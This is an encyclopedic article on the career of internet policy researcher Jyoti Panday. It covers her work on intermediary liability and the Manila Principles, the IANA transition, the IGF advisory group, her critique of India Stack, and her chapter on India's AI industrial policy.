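# Jyoti Panday: career and work on internet, data and AI governance

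## Education and digital rights work before Georgia Tech

Jyoti Panday is an internet policy researcher and Regional Director for Asia at the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group in the School of Public Policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). IGP, co-founded by the internet scholar Milton Mueller, studies who makes the rules of the internet and on what authority. According to Tech Policy Press' profile, *Jyoti Panday*, her subjects there include the political economy of digital platforms, data governance, AI policy and the semiconductor trade. Before joining IGP, she did digital rights work in India, where she wrote mostly about online speech and the bodies that run the internet's core systems.

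Internet governance is the process by which governments, companies, engineers and civil society make the rules, standards and institutions that run the internet. It covers technical questions, such as who keeps the master list of domain names, and political ones, such as when a court may order a website to remove a post. Multistakeholder governance lets companies, technical experts and civil society take part in the decisions alongside governments, while multilateral governance leaves the decisions to states. Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of a platform, host or internet provider for what its users post.

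### Studies, posts and dates

Panday has an MSc in Public Policy from Queen Mary, University of London. Her biographies don't give the year, but she had graduated by June 2015, when a student-run law forum at NALSAR University of Law published a two-part article by Panday (2015) and introduced her as a Queen Mary graduate. By then she worked at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bangalore. As a programme officer there, she worked on internet governance and intermediaries' role in protecting users' rights. Her starting date is not public. The ten latest items on her author page, the Centre for Internet and Society's *Jyoti Panday*, date from May 2015 to April 2016.

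Her 2016 speaker profile for APrIGF, the Asia-Pacific regional forum on internet governance, lists her as a former CIS officer and a consultant to the telecom research centre of the Indian Institute of Management, Ahmedabad. By October 2017 she was Asia Policy Fellow at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group based in San Francisco. *Regulating OTTs a risky move* (Bushell-Embling, 2017), a report on one of her articles, gives her that title.

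Those dates place the Ahmedabad post before the EFF fellowship. The Internet Governance Project's biography, *Jyoti Panday*, gives the opposite order, with Ahmedabad as the job she held just before IGP. Both accounts can be right if she kept the Ahmedabad post during the fellowship or returned to it afterwards. The public record does not show which happened, or why she made any of the moves.

### The Manila Principles and section 79

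A platform that carries millions of posts cannot check each one. If it is liable for all of them, its safest course is to delete whatever anyone complains about. But without any platform liability, someone defamed by an anonymous account may have nobody to sue. Participants in a 2025 workshop documented by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) saw the same tension between impunity, if immunity is too broad, and over-removal and private censorship, if it is too narrow.

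The Manila Principles, a civil society framework of 2015, are one attempt to fix a point between the two. CIS and EFF both belonged to the coalition that drafted them. Panday "helped develop" the Principles, in the words of the Internet Governance Project biography, which has no detail of her share in the work. There are six:

1. The law should shield intermediaries from liability for content that others post and that they have not modified. It should never oblige them to monitor content in advance.
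2. Nobody may require an intermediary to restrict content without an order from an independent judicial authority that has found the material unlawful.
3. Requests to restrict content must be clear and must follow due process. An intermediary may have to pass a complaint on to the user, but it need not judge whether the content is legal.
4. Restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, which means the least content, the smallest territory and the shortest time that will serve.
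5. Users have a right to be heard, normally before the restriction takes effect, and a right to appeal. Content that came down wrongly goes back up.
6. Governments and companies must be open about their rules and about what they restrict.

A hypothetical case shows what these would change in India. An anonymous account posts an accusation that a Delhi journalist takes bribes, and she complains to the platform.

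Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act gives online platforms immunity for their users' posts on certain conditions, including that they act once they have "actual knowledge" of unlawful content. Until March 2015, a complaint alone could count as that knowledge. The platform then had to decide whether the post fell under a list in the government's 2011 rules, which included undefined terms such as "disparaging" and "grossly harmful". A platform risked losing its immunity if it kept the post up, but faced little legal risk if it deleted it.

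In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court ruled that a private complaint no longer counts as actual knowledge. The complainant needs an order telling the platform to remove the post on one of the grounds for limiting speech in Article 19(2) of the constitution. The platform must then act quickly or lose its immunity. Panday's *Role of Intermediaries in Countering Online Abuse* concluded that Twitter could leave a post up until a court order arrived. This is a little too simple, because Joshi's *Indian Intermediary Liability Regime* notes that a government order can have the same effect.

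Under the Manila Principles, the platform would forward the complaint to the post's author without ruling on it, and the author could withdraw the post or defend it. If the author defended it, the journalist would go to a judge. The judge's order would have to find the post unlawful and include its exact address, the evidence and, where relevant, an end date for the restriction. The author could contest the order and appeal. The platform would remove only that post and put a notice in its place. If the platform ignored the order, it would face a penalty proportionate to that failure but would not be liable for the libel itself.

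After *Shreya Singhal*, Indian law and the Principles agree on the main step, an order from outside the company, but differ on whether a government department may issue it. Joshi, whose report for CIS received funding from Facebook India, wanted Parliament to add the duty to forward complaints and to limit the penalty for platforms that disobey. He also pointed out that the ruling left platforms free to delete lawful posts under their own terms of service, and that the 2011 rules obliged them to publish terms forbidding a good deal of lawful speech.

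The government has since replaced those rules. The 2021 version added numerous conditions, according to *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*. On 30 March 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) proposed further amendments and allowed about two weeks for comment. Activists quoted in The Wire's *The Building of a Censorship Infrastructure* called that too short.

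### Online abuse and the case for stricter duties

Panday's 2015 article starts with the case of Swati Chaturvedi, a Delhi journalist who went to the police after an anonymous Twitter account posted slanderous and sexually explicit comments about her. The tweets were gone within hours, though Twitter itself had done nothing. Panday's view was largely that Twitter should not have acted, at least if acting meant deciding for itself which speech was lawful. She argued that companies are badly placed to judge defamation, obscenity or political speech, and that vague rules push them to delete too much.

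In the second part of *Role of Intermediaries in Countering Online Abuse*, Panday describes how tools for reporting abuse can be used against the victims they are meant to protect. Facebook blocked the account of Sreemoyee Kundu, herself a target of online abuse, after a crowd of hostile users reported it. Panday called this risk "mob justice". She also noted that blocking is easy to evade. The account that attacked Chaturvedi, for example, changed its name twice before deleting its tweets.

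Panday thought India's liability regime was insufficient against harassment and wanted both targeted regulation and softer measures. She argued that the rules should vary with the type of intermediary and the severity of the harm, and that users should have a clear route of appeal. She named the Manila Principles as a way forward. In the first half of the article she says strong immunity is crucial to free expression, but in the second she writes that it is only fair to hold intermediaries responsible for damage that users do to one another. The first Manila Principle rules out such liability for content the intermediary has not modified, and she does not say how she would reconcile these positions.

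The main case for stricter duties came from the European Court of Human Rights that same month. In *Delfi AS v Estonia*, its Grand Chamber upheld an Estonian news portal's liability for hateful comments by readers. The judges reasoned that a large commercial portal can prevent or quickly remove such comments more easily than a potential victim can monitor the internet. They therefore did not consider it private censorship to require effective measures against hate speech. Panday objected that this amounted to strict liability, since a platform could be at fault for content it did not know about, and that companies would restrict comments to be safe. Her worry about incentives is sound, but the judgment is narrower than she implied. The court limited it to commercial news portals and excluded social media platforms that offer no content of their own, so it did not settle what Twitter owed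 Chaturvedi.

In *Legislating an Absolute Liability Standard for Intermediaries for Gendered Cyber Abuse*, Raghavan goes much further than the Strasbourg judges and proposes absolute liability, the strictest standard in India's law of damages. Indian courts developed it for hazardous industry, and it does not allow the usual defences. Raghavan practises at the Bombay High Court and wrote for the Indian group IT for Change's project on sexist hate speech.

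Much of this disagreement is about who should suffer from delays and mistakes. If platforms have to remove posts only after a court order, a woman under attack must litigate post by post, in courts that even Joshi, who favours the rule, recognises may be overburdened. He suggested a faster judicial procedure for online content. Panday's article does not address the problem, and this omission is the weakest part of her case. Punishing platforms for every post they miss would lead to more wrongful removals, and Kundu's experience suggests that some of these would affect the women the rule was meant to help. Deciding which harm is larger requires evidence, and Panday had a handful of Indian cases.

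### India and the transfer of the internet's registries

At the same time, Panday was following a dispute over the internet's address system. The IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, are the work of keeping the registries of top-level domains (such as ".in" or ".com"), the numerical addresses of machines, and the technical codes that software relies on. ICANN, a private non-profit corporation in California, did this work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. A US agency had to approve each change to the list of top-level domains. Its check was clerical, but it had leverage over ICANN because it could offer the contract to another organization.

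In March 2014 the US government announced that it would hand this oversight to the "global multistakeholder community" and ruled out a government-led successor. This conflicted with India's position. *IANA Transition*, a 2014 briefing from the Centre for Internet and Society, recounts that Indian diplomats had long preferred multilateral control. Indian civil society was divided. In 2015 the Indian government endorsed the multistakeholder approach, and its objections then shifted to the design of the transfer.

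Under the mid-2015 draft plan, ICANN would take over the US government's role and contract a new subsidiary of its own, Post-Transition IANA, to run the registries. Panday (2015), in *IANA Transition Stewardship & ICANN Accountability (II)*, set out the Indian government's objection that the plan relied entirely on ICANN to police itself. The government considered this worse than US oversight in one respect, because countries or users unhappy with how ICANN made domain name policy would have no way to replace it. India preferred an earlier draft, in which a small separate company would hold the contract and could award it elsewhere.

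Panday was reporting a government's view here, though sympathetically. Her own demands were about ICANN's internal workings. ICANN had no members, so nobody outside the board could dismiss a director, and a committee of board members heard appeals against the board's decisions. She wanted a membership with the power to remove directors and check changes to the bylaws. She also wanted fuller accounts. The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) had sent ICANN ten requests for information over the winter of 2014–15 and received nine answers, seven of which contained very little new information. CIS's *IANA Transition & ICANN Accountability Process and India's Position* records that Panday took part in a workshop on India's position on 30 May 2015, where CIS raised ICANN's finances and its influence over markets.

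The first paper in Panday's series for the Centre for Internet and Society criticises the process as a plain conflict of interest, because ICANN was organising the talks on a contract that it held and wanted to keep. Most members of the group coordinating the plan came from ICANN's circles. People from developing countries struggled to take part in long technical discussions without adequate translation. *Response by the Centre for Internet and Society to the Draft Proposal* (Prakash and Panday, August 2015) says India has "dual interests" in a secure and independent domain name system that serves development and in a transfer that would make the registry operator properly international.

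The US contract ended on 1 October 2016, and an ICANN affiliate took over the work. The affiliate was a non-profit public benefit corporation, the legal form Mueller had recommended. India did not get its separate contract-holder. The first CIS paper acknowledges Mueller's writing for IGP as one of its guides, so Panday was drawing on the group's work well before she joined it.

### Who sits on the forum's advisory group

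The transfer rested on the idea that a multistakeholder community could stand in for a government. In *Mapping MAG* (2016), her longest study for CIS, Panday examined a body meant to embody that idea, the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) of the Internet Governance Forum. The group plans the programme for the Forum, an annual United Nations meeting at which governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy. Panday looked at who had sat on the group in its first ten years and how they had joined it.

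Lists of members for 2010 to 2015 were on the forum's website, and Panday obtained the earlier ones from its secretariat. She counted 196 people, sorted them into five groups, and looked at region, gender and length of service. Panday and Chattapadhyay, in *IGF MAG Membership Analysis, 2006-2015*, made the data public. Governments came out as the largest group, with about 40% of members, and industry second. Her percentages do not all match her head-counts:

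| Group | People counted | Share Panday gives | Share of 196 from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 76 (the remainder) | 39.3% | 38.8% |
| Industry | 64 | 35.7% | 32.7% |
| Civil society | 33 | 17% | 16.8% |
| Academia | 13 | 6% | 6.6% |
| Technical community | 10 | 5% | 5.1% |

Civil society, academia and the technical community together make up 28.6% by the counts and 24.8% in her text. The groups rank in the same order in both.

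The figures depend mostly on how members are classified. *Multi-stakeholder Advisory Group Analysis* (Panday, 2015), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, looked at the 49 members who had served for more than three years. Only five of them, about 10%, belonged solely to civil society. Many belonged to two groups, and counting them in both raises civil society's share to 28%, just below government's 29%. The 2016 paper devotes only one sentence to how it handled such overlaps, so its low figure for civil society is less certain than it looks.

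Panday also suspected that industry had tried to capture the group in 2012, when she counted 40 industry representatives. That count is hard to believe, because the group had fewer than 60 seats and she attributes about 40% of them to governments throughout. Her findings on turnover are more persuasive. All nine civil society members in 2015 were in their first year, which left them little time to build influence, while seven people over the decade had served the full eight years.

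The best-supported finding, which does not depend on percentages, is about how MAG members were selected. Nobody had published the selection criteria, and the secretariat had no records of nominations. UN officials in New York made the appointments, taking regional and gender balance into account, and often passed over the groups' nominees. Of the 21 new members in 2016, only eight were their groups' official choices. Panday's main recommendation was therefore to make the selection process more open. She also wanted the forum to settle a dispute dating from its founding over whether the MAG only plans a conference or should help produce policy recommendations.

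Panday explained the pattern with a theory from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who held that organisations in the same field grow alike, especially when they depend on one source of money or deal closely with the state. She argued that the forum, which depends on the UN for its existence, had adopted the UN's habits of sharing out seats by region and giving governments a lot of weight. This is plausible, but her data cannot test it, because she studied one organisation and the theory, as she notes, is about resemblance across many.

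Panday still supported the multistakeholder model she was criticising. In a true multistakeholder system, she wrote, states have a role but cannot claim authority without the consent of the other participants. She cited, among the alternatives not adopted, a proposal that Mueller and John Mathiason had written for IGP in 2006 for a bureau of twelve instead of the forty or so members the UN appointed.

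### Work for UNESCO and EFF

Panday's biographies credit her with UNESCO's 2017 media freedom report for Asia Pacific. This appears to be the 2017/2018 Asia Pacific regional overview in UNESCO's *World trends in freedom of expression and media development*. According to The Communication Initiative, the series covers 2012 to 2017 and examines media freedom, pluralism and independence, and the safety of journalists. It is part of UNESCO's work on the UN development goals, which include public access to information.

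The EFF article that Bushell-Embling reported in October 2017 dealt with "over-the-top" services, the regulators' name for messaging, calling and video applications that run over somebody else's network. Most had never needed a licence. The article described governments in developing countries rushing to impose local taxes, security obligations and content rules on these services, often under pressure from telephone companies that wanted protection from competition. Indonesia, Thailand and India were considering such rules, which could also threaten net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. Panday's CIS articles had treated regulation of platforms chiefly as a threat to speech. The EFF article also treated it as a way for some companies to gain an advantage over others, and Panday returns throughout her later research to the question of which companies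 gain from a state's digital rules.

EFF was also following Aadhaar, India's biometric digital identity system. In August 2017, nine Supreme Court judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, in a case that arose from a challenge to Aadhaar. EFF welcomed the ruling and expected Aadhaar to have trouble meeting the new standard, though the judges had left the scheme's validity for a later hearing. Aadhaar is the identity layer of India Stack, the set of state-backed digital platforms that Panday later studied at IGP.

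## Joining the Internet Governance Project and studying India Stack

Panday joined the Internet Governance Project (IGP) sometime between October 2017, when she was at EFF, and 27 January 2021, when she moderated a panel on data regulation. *Summary of Panel Discussion* (Nadika N, 2021) lists her as the panel's moderator and an IGP researcher, and is the earliest public record of her at IGP. Her IGP biography doesn't include a joining date.

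IGP was based at Syracuse University for more than a decade and moved to Georgia Tech when it recruited Mueller. The group is sceptical of governments' claims to territorial authority over digital networks. Mueller published "Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace" in 2020, and in 2022 he and a co-author applied the term neo-mercantilism to the way the United States and China control platforms' access to their markets. Mercantilists treat trade as a contest between states, in which each government backs its own firms and holds back foreign ones. Panday later applied the term to India.

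She had already published "Data Protection as a Social Value" in India's *Economic and Political Weekly* in December 2017 and, with Jeremy Malcolm, a 2018 article on the political economy of data localisation, meaning rules that keep data inside a country. The 2021 panel was about non-personal data, such as weather measurements or anonymised customer records, which an Indian government committee had proposed making companies share. Panday asked whether regulators had turned to non-personal data to get around the limits that privacy law would impose. She also predicted friction between the two authorities India was planning, because one would protect data and the other would make it available for economic use. Raegan MacDonald of Mozilla, one of the panellists, said that perfect anonymisation is impossible, which makes it hard to separate personal from non-personal data.

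### From an identity check to a loan

Panday's main work at the Internet Governance Project (IGP) is *India Stack: Public-Private Roads to Data Sovereignty*, a paper of about ninety pages that IGP dates to 1 September 2023. In software, a stack is a set of layers that work together to run an application. iSPIRT, an alliance of Indian software entrepreneurs, gave the name India Stack to a group of platforms for identity, documents, payments and data sharing. Other companies' software connects to these platforms through application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed rules for how one program makes a request to another. Governments increasingly call such platforms digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared systems on which public and private services run.

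Suppose Meera, a tailor in Jaipur, wants a loan for a second sewing machine. When she enrolled in Aadhaar, an operator recorded her biometrics, and software compared them with the central database to check that she hadn't already enrolled. To open a bank account, she gives the bank her Aadhaar number and a fingerprint or one-time password. The bank sends these through an approved intermediary to the central database. If they match, the bank receives a signed and encrypted record of her name, age and address, so it doesn't need photocopies of her documents.

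Her official papers are in DigiLocker, an online store where government departments and insurers issue documents as digitally signed files. Since 2017, these files have had the same standing as paper documents. She can let the lender fetch one.

Meera pays for cloth through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money directly between bank accounts. She scans the wholesaler's code with a phone app and enters a PIN. The payment involves at least seven parties: Meera, the wholesaler, their banks, the app on each side, and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the system. Neither Meera nor the wholesaler pays a fee.

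The lender now wants to see Meera's income records, which her bank holds. She asks an account aggregator, a company licensed to carry financial data, to fetch them, and approves an electronic consent form that names the parties, the data and the purpose. The bank releases the records to the aggregator, which passes them to the lender and is not allowed to keep them or use them for anything else. The lender pays the aggregator's fee. Meera can withdraw her consent later. The IMF's *Data by People, for People* (2023) reports that this process cut the wait for credit from months to days in individual cases, including that of a small business that avoided bankruptcy.

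The layers were at very different stages when Panday wrote:

| Layer | Platform | Who runs it | Use in Panday's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Aadhaar | The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body | 1.3 billion numbers issued |
| Documents | DigiLocker | Licensed providers under a government authority | About 150 million users |
| Payments | UPI | NPCI, a non-profit company that banks own | About 74 billion transactions in 2022 |
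| Data sharing | Account aggregators | Companies with a financial regulator's licence | 4.02 million linked bank accounts |

UPI has since grown to more than 20 billion transactions a month, according to Ikigai Law's *FinTales Edition 42* (2026). That is over three times the monthly average for 2022. The IMF article's figure for account aggregators, 1.1 billion accounts that "can now reap benefits", counts accounts whose owners could share data. By Panday's figure, people had actually linked less than 0.4% of that number.

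### Restriction and accumulation

The Internet Governance Project announcement lists four questions that Panday asks. When and why did India start to base its technology policy on sovereignty? How does it define that approach for data? How does India Stack put the approach into practice, and what problems result? She approaches them historically, working through committee reports, central bank circulars, court rulings and public statements, starting with the economic planning of the 1950s.

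In those decades, she writes, the state financed large enterprises in critical industries, used regulation to favour certain firms, and created demand by buying their products for the public sector. Liberalisation in the 1980s and 1990s loosened this system but did not end it. When software exports slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, Indian firms looked for work at home, and large government projects were an obvious source. The Modi government, elected in 2014, first courted foreign investors and later adopted self-reliance as a slogan.

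Data sovereignty is a state's claim to authority over data produced in its territory or by its people. Panday divides India's version into two strategies, restriction and accumulation. Restriction keeps data in the country or away from certain companies. In April 2018, for example, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave payment companies six months to store their Indian payments data only in India. Accumulation gets data flowing to the state and to Indian firms. A 2018 draft e-commerce policy would have made foreign companies share data with Indian ones in return for market access, but the government withdrew it after opposition.

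Supporters justify both strategies in the language of colonialism. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries and India's richest man, has called data a vital national resource and proposed a programme to keep it in India. Panday replies that exchanging data is nothing like military occupation, and that the comparison distracts from surveillance by India's own government.

She argues more convincingly against the other common justification, that sovereignty "empowers" individuals. People with real control over their data might store it with a foreign company, so individual control should weaken the state's claim. This is correct but incomplete, because individual control and state power can also work together. Banks had resisted opening their systems to financial technology firms, so the central bank had to create the licensed channel through which Meera can send her records to a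 competitor.

### Was there a market failure?

Panday mainly argues that the state backs India Stack to extend its authority over data, not because markets had failed. Her own historical account is the best evidence against ruling out market failure as a reason. In the late 2000s, electronic transfers mostly served city-dwellers who already had bank accounts. Payment systems used incompatible proprietary standards, and the central bank saw this fragmentation as a barrier to wider use. Private firms had left a large population unserved and had little reason to connect with one another, which is close to a textbook market failure.

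Sunil Abraham's *Unified Payment Interface*, a policy brief for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, presents UPI as state-led design that corrected entrenched failures and gave people access to instant payments. Abraham does not support India Stack uncritically, since Panday cites him as a critic of Aadhaar's use of biometrics. But his brief is subtitled "Towards Greater Cyber Sovereignty", so he evidently sees no conflict between correcting a market and asserting national control. The brief reports 1.34 billion UPI transactions in June 2020, well before the system reached its present size.

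The order of events also complicates Panday's claim. Aadhaar grew out of worries about border security after the 1999 war with Pakistan and about fraud in food subsidies. NPCI grew out of banks wanting shared retail payment systems and their rivalry with American card networks. The localisation order came two years after UPI's launch. Sovereignty therefore better explains how the state has used these platforms than why they exist. NPCI's RuPay cards, launched in 2012 to challenge Visa and Mastercard, are an early exception. Panday partly concedes the point when she writes that India Stack came from converging organisations as much as from deliberate policy.

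### The National Information Utility

She bases her claim about state-market collaboration on a plan by a finance ministry advisory group. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys and the first chairman of UIDAI, chaired the group. It proposed National Information Utilities, private companies with a public purpose that would design and run complex government technology. Private owners would hold at least 51%. The government would sit on the board, set strategy and help fund the launch, then become an ordinary paying customer. In theory it could switch to another provider, but the group admitted that such utilities were "essentially set up as natural monopolies".

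Panday concludes that the model "kickstarted" India Stack. This overstates the model's role, because she also writes that UIDAI and NPCI seem to have been its blueprint, so they came first. Neither organization fits the ownership rule, because UIDAI began as an office attached to the Planning Commission and public sector banks own most of NPCI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) accordingly classifies Aadhaar as government-run and UPI as a public-private hybrid.

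The platforms do share a way of working with the model. Nilekani recruited private-sector volunteers to build Aadhaar. iSPIRT volunteers helped design UPI, and the private company Juspay wrote the software library inside every UPI app. Panday cites a video in which Pramod Varma, Aadhaar's chief architect, says the team chose to be volunteers to avoid India's Right to Information Act and its public auditor. NPCI is also outside that Act, although the public auditor does audit it. Panday objects that the state has handed the writing of standards and rules, along with the software work, to bodies that the public cannot easily question. The evidence for this is strong, regardless of whether the platforms or the model came first.

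### How the state created scale

Panday also argues that private businesses have used the state's reach to grow larger than they could have alone. A 2014 government scheme let people open a basic bank account with a mobile number and Aadhaar, and banks opened 180 million accounts in its first year. In November 2016 the government cancelled the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, and people short of cash turned to digital payments. Since January 2020 banks have not been allowed to charge merchants for UPI payments, and businesses with annual revenue above 500 million rupees must accept them or pay a daily fine.

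The government put 15 billion rupees into compensating the industry for free payments in 2021, while the industry estimated its costs at 80 billion. Panday argues that this leaves payment companies dependent on subsidy and pushes them to earn money from customers' data, for example by selling loans. Large companies can also absorb the losses longer than small ones.

The pressure to use Aadhaar was more direct. Between 2013 and 2017 the Supreme Court repeatedly ordered that nobody should lose benefits for lack of an Aadhaar number. The government avoided the word "mandatory" but kept requiring the number, and linked it to 22 schemes in the first three months of 2017. The court later struck down the clause that let private companies use Aadhaar to authenticate people under a contract. A 2019 law restored much of that access, subject to official approval.

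### Who are the national champions?

The Internet Governance Project paper's most serious charge is that India Stack was meant to embed "hand-picked national champions" in the digital economy. Panday's best evidence is how the RBI and NPCI treated foreign payment companies. WhatsApp was ready to launch payments in November 2019, but the RBI intervened over data storage and the service waited another year for approval. NPCI then limited it to 20 million users and later raised the cap to 100 million, when WhatsApp had about 500 million users in India. In 2021 the RBI barred Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from taking on new customers because they had not met the data localisation rules. Meanwhile, Indian groups including Adani and Reliance Jio were investing in data centres.

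But two American-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, had about 81% of the UPI app market when Panday wrote. The government's own app, BHIM, lost ground when its cashback payments stopped. NPCI announced a 30% cap on any app's share of transactions, then postponed the deadline to December 2024. If the aim was to put Indian apps on top, it had failed. Panday does not explain how her charge fits with her own 81% figure.

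The charge fits NPCI itself much better. It owns UPI, writes the rules for companies that use it and runs an app that competes with theirs. The RBI considered licensing rivals to NPCI but abandoned the plan, saying the bidders had offered nothing innovative. Panday calls for an independent payments regulator.

Even then, nationality may not be the best guide to who won. NPCI at first kept digital wallets, which hold prepaid money outside a bank account, from connecting to UPI. That hurt Indian wallet companies as well as foreign ones. An article on The Leap Blog describes the RBI's wallet rules as de facto industrial policy that favours some business models over others. By November 2024, UPI handled more than 25 times as many transactions as wallets and similar prepaid products. The rules helped banks and the system they own, and two foreign-owned apps then won most of the customers.

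Suyash Rai of Carnegie India argues in the Indian news outlet ThePrint that the state should be neutral between providers and let the market choose, because a monopoly entrusted with innovation may eventually slow it down. His argument doesn't require a theory of national champions. Panday goes further and writes that it would have been better if India Stack's services had operated purely in the market. She doesn't show that private firms would have connected their systems or served poor customers without state pressure, and her history of payments before UPI suggests they wouldn't have.

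### Inclusion, openness and consent

Defenders of India Stack judge it mainly by how many people it reaches. *The organisation of digital payments in India* (Cornelli, Frost and colleagues, 2024), a note published by the research network SUERF, examines why UPI succeeded and credits it with rapid progress on financial inclusion without harm to consumer protection or financial stability. Panday accepts some of the gains. For instance, linking ration cards to Aadhaar made it easier for migrant workers to collect subsidised food away from their home state.

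She is less confident about consumer protection. The finance ministry counted over 95,000 UPI fraud cases in 2022–23, up from 77,000 two years earlier. With 74 billion payments in 2022, that is roughly one reported case per 780,000 payments. Panday rightly adds that many victims never report fraud and that payment apps had no duty to report it to NPCI or the RBI, so the true rate is unknown. Her stronger criticism is that banks send fraud victims to the police, who rarely pursue small losses.

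The other main defence of India Stack is that its interfaces are open. Any approved company can build on UPI, and 382 banks had joined by the time of the paper. Panday responds that a closed group wrote the specifications. Both points are true, because a developer can connect to UPI without having any say in its rules. Similarly, anyone could attend the Internet Governance Forum while UN officials chose its advisory group.

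The debate over the consent layer extends to the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), the general design behind account aggregators, which its backers want to extend to health and telecoms. The *DEPA Executive Summary* (2020), from the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, promised a "historic step" towards individual control of personal data. Hariharan (2022), in *How India is Reimagining Consent to Empower People*, also thought DEPA gave people more control, but described it as still in its infancy and without a settled business model.

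Panday objects that DEPA treats privacy as a series of individual bargains. Meera would have to understand what each lender will do with her records, and she could not easily refuse if she needed the loan. Consent allows a company to have the data but does not limit how much it may ask for. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* largely concedes this. It quotes NITI Aayog's own 2020 warning that consent cannot be the only safeguard against misuse, and calls account aggregators only a first version.

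The paper criticises India's lack of a data protection law, but Parliament had passed one in August 2023, before IGP published the paper. The law keeps consent managers, companies that handle people's permissions much as account aggregators do. They must register with a Data Protection Board and deal with users' complaints within set times, according to the International Bar Association's *Consent managers*. These rules give Meera somewhere to complain, but they do not address Panday's point about her weak bargaining position.

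### Whose sovereignty

Later writers mostly agree with Panday on the broad question of motive, including some who admire the result that Panday criticises. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, find that the government treats non-personal data mainly as a national resource that should be shared to benefit domestic firms and India's digital sovereignty. *Digital Sovereignty and Payments* (2024), a book chapter on NPCI, also describes UPI as an exercise of sovereignty, but is more favourable to the design. Suri (2026) praises UPI as a sign that the world's financial traffic could one day run through India.

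Panday argues that control by the Indian state is not the same as control by Indians. UIDAI centralised its biometric database partly for national security, yet a freedom of information request showed that its contractors, several of them foreign, had full access to biometric data as part of their work. India's public auditor found that UIDAI had issued Aadhaar numbers for years without verifying people's documents. Panday also cites reports of repeated breaches, which UIDAI denies. The law lets the state obtain Aadhaar data on national security grounds. People cannot replace a stolen fingerprint, and UIDAI's contracts restrict their ability to have their data deleted.

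These failures show that storing data in India does not by itself make it safe or its holders accountable. Panday offers no comparison with private or foreign systems, so the failures are not evidence that those would have done better. Her most useful recommendation is an independent audit of India Stack's costs and achievements.

The argument matters outside India because the Indian government is promoting the model abroad. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to get the other members to agree to work towards a global framework for DPI, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Webinar Analyzing India Stack* (2023). Panday took her criticism to an international audience too, organising a workshop with Mueller for that year's UN Internet Governance Forum. The forum's *Emerging Norms for Digital Public Infrastructure* (2023) lists Varma, whose remark about volunteers she had quoted,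 as a speaker. In December 2024 she organised another workshop under the same title in Riyadh. Digital Watch's *WS #257 Emerging Norms for Digital Public Infrastructure* lists a French ambassador and the coordinator of a European digital wallet consortium among the speakers.

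## Writing on India's AI policy since 2024

In March 2024 Panday and Mila T. Samdub, who also writes on India's digital infrastructure, published a chapter in a collection from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies. *Promises and Pitfalls of India's AI Industrial Policy* examines how the Indian state tries to build an AI industry through subsidies, preferential access and public platforms. Much of the chapter is about sovereign AI, the aim of national control over AI computing power, data and models.

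The chapter grew at least partly out of Panday's work on data. A footnote cites her 2023 India Stack paper for a "thorough critique" of state-built data platforms, and the chapter's argument about data for AI follows that paper closely. Her path from data to AI policy is inferred from these texts, not taken from her own account, but it is consistent with her biographies. In her AI Now Institute biography, she is a researcher on internet governance, platforms and data, while her later Tech Policy Press profile adds AI policy and the semiconductor trade. She was IGP's Regional Director for Asia by January 2025, though the date of her appointment is not public.

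### A reactive policy?

Panday and Samdub begin by claiming that India's AI policy is "more reactive than strategic", improvised in response to geopolitical demands. In April 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said that India would not regulate AI. Two months later he called for rules to protect users. In December 2023 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced an India AI Mission, although a National AI Mission had existed since 2018. Meanwhile, NITI Aayog was publishing principles while the IT ministry, MeitY, worked on its own rules.

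The mission was more than an announcement, since the cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion). Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces many of its elements to an expert report of October 2023. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026) differs from the chapter more directly, describing a consistent direction of promoting Indian innovation, using AI for development, and avoiding pre-emptive rules that might hold companies back.

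Jai Vipra's view is closer to that of Panday and Samdub. In *Towards AI sovereignty*, Vipra credits India with significant progress on computing capacity and data protection but finds that it lacks strategic coherence. This support is only partly independent, because Vipra co-wrote an AI Now report on computing power that the chapter cites. On balance, the government's aims have been steadier than Panday and Samdub suggest, though its rules have been less so, as the history of one advisory in March 2024 shows below.

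### Sovereign AI on foreign chips

Developers train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Chandrasekhar said in 2023 that an Indian AI industry driven by Google, Meta and local firms would not be enough, and that India must have "our own sovereign AI". Panday and Samdub examine whether the supply chain can support this ambition.

They start with chip manufacturing. India had offered over $10 billion in incentives, covering up to half the cost of a plant, but nobody had set up a fabrication plant under the scheme when they wrote. The plants planned under it would make older kinds of chips, for phones and cars. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had admitted that India was far from being able to make GPUs. About a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, but almost all work for foreign companies such as Intel and Nvidia.

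The next layer is computing power. In 2023 the government launched AIRAWAT, a supercomputer in Pune for start-ups and researchers, and housed it in a state facility to avoid depending on Amazon or Microsoft. The GPUs still came from Nvidia. AIRAWAT had 656 of them, while Meta and Microsoft were training models on machines with more than ten thousand. Panday and Samdub acknowledge that AIRAWAT's prices were competitive and that it might give start-ups computing power they could not otherwise get. An expert group had also proposed a public-private cluster of 25,000 GPUs, but Panday and Samdub expected it to leave the existing distribution of power largely unchanged.

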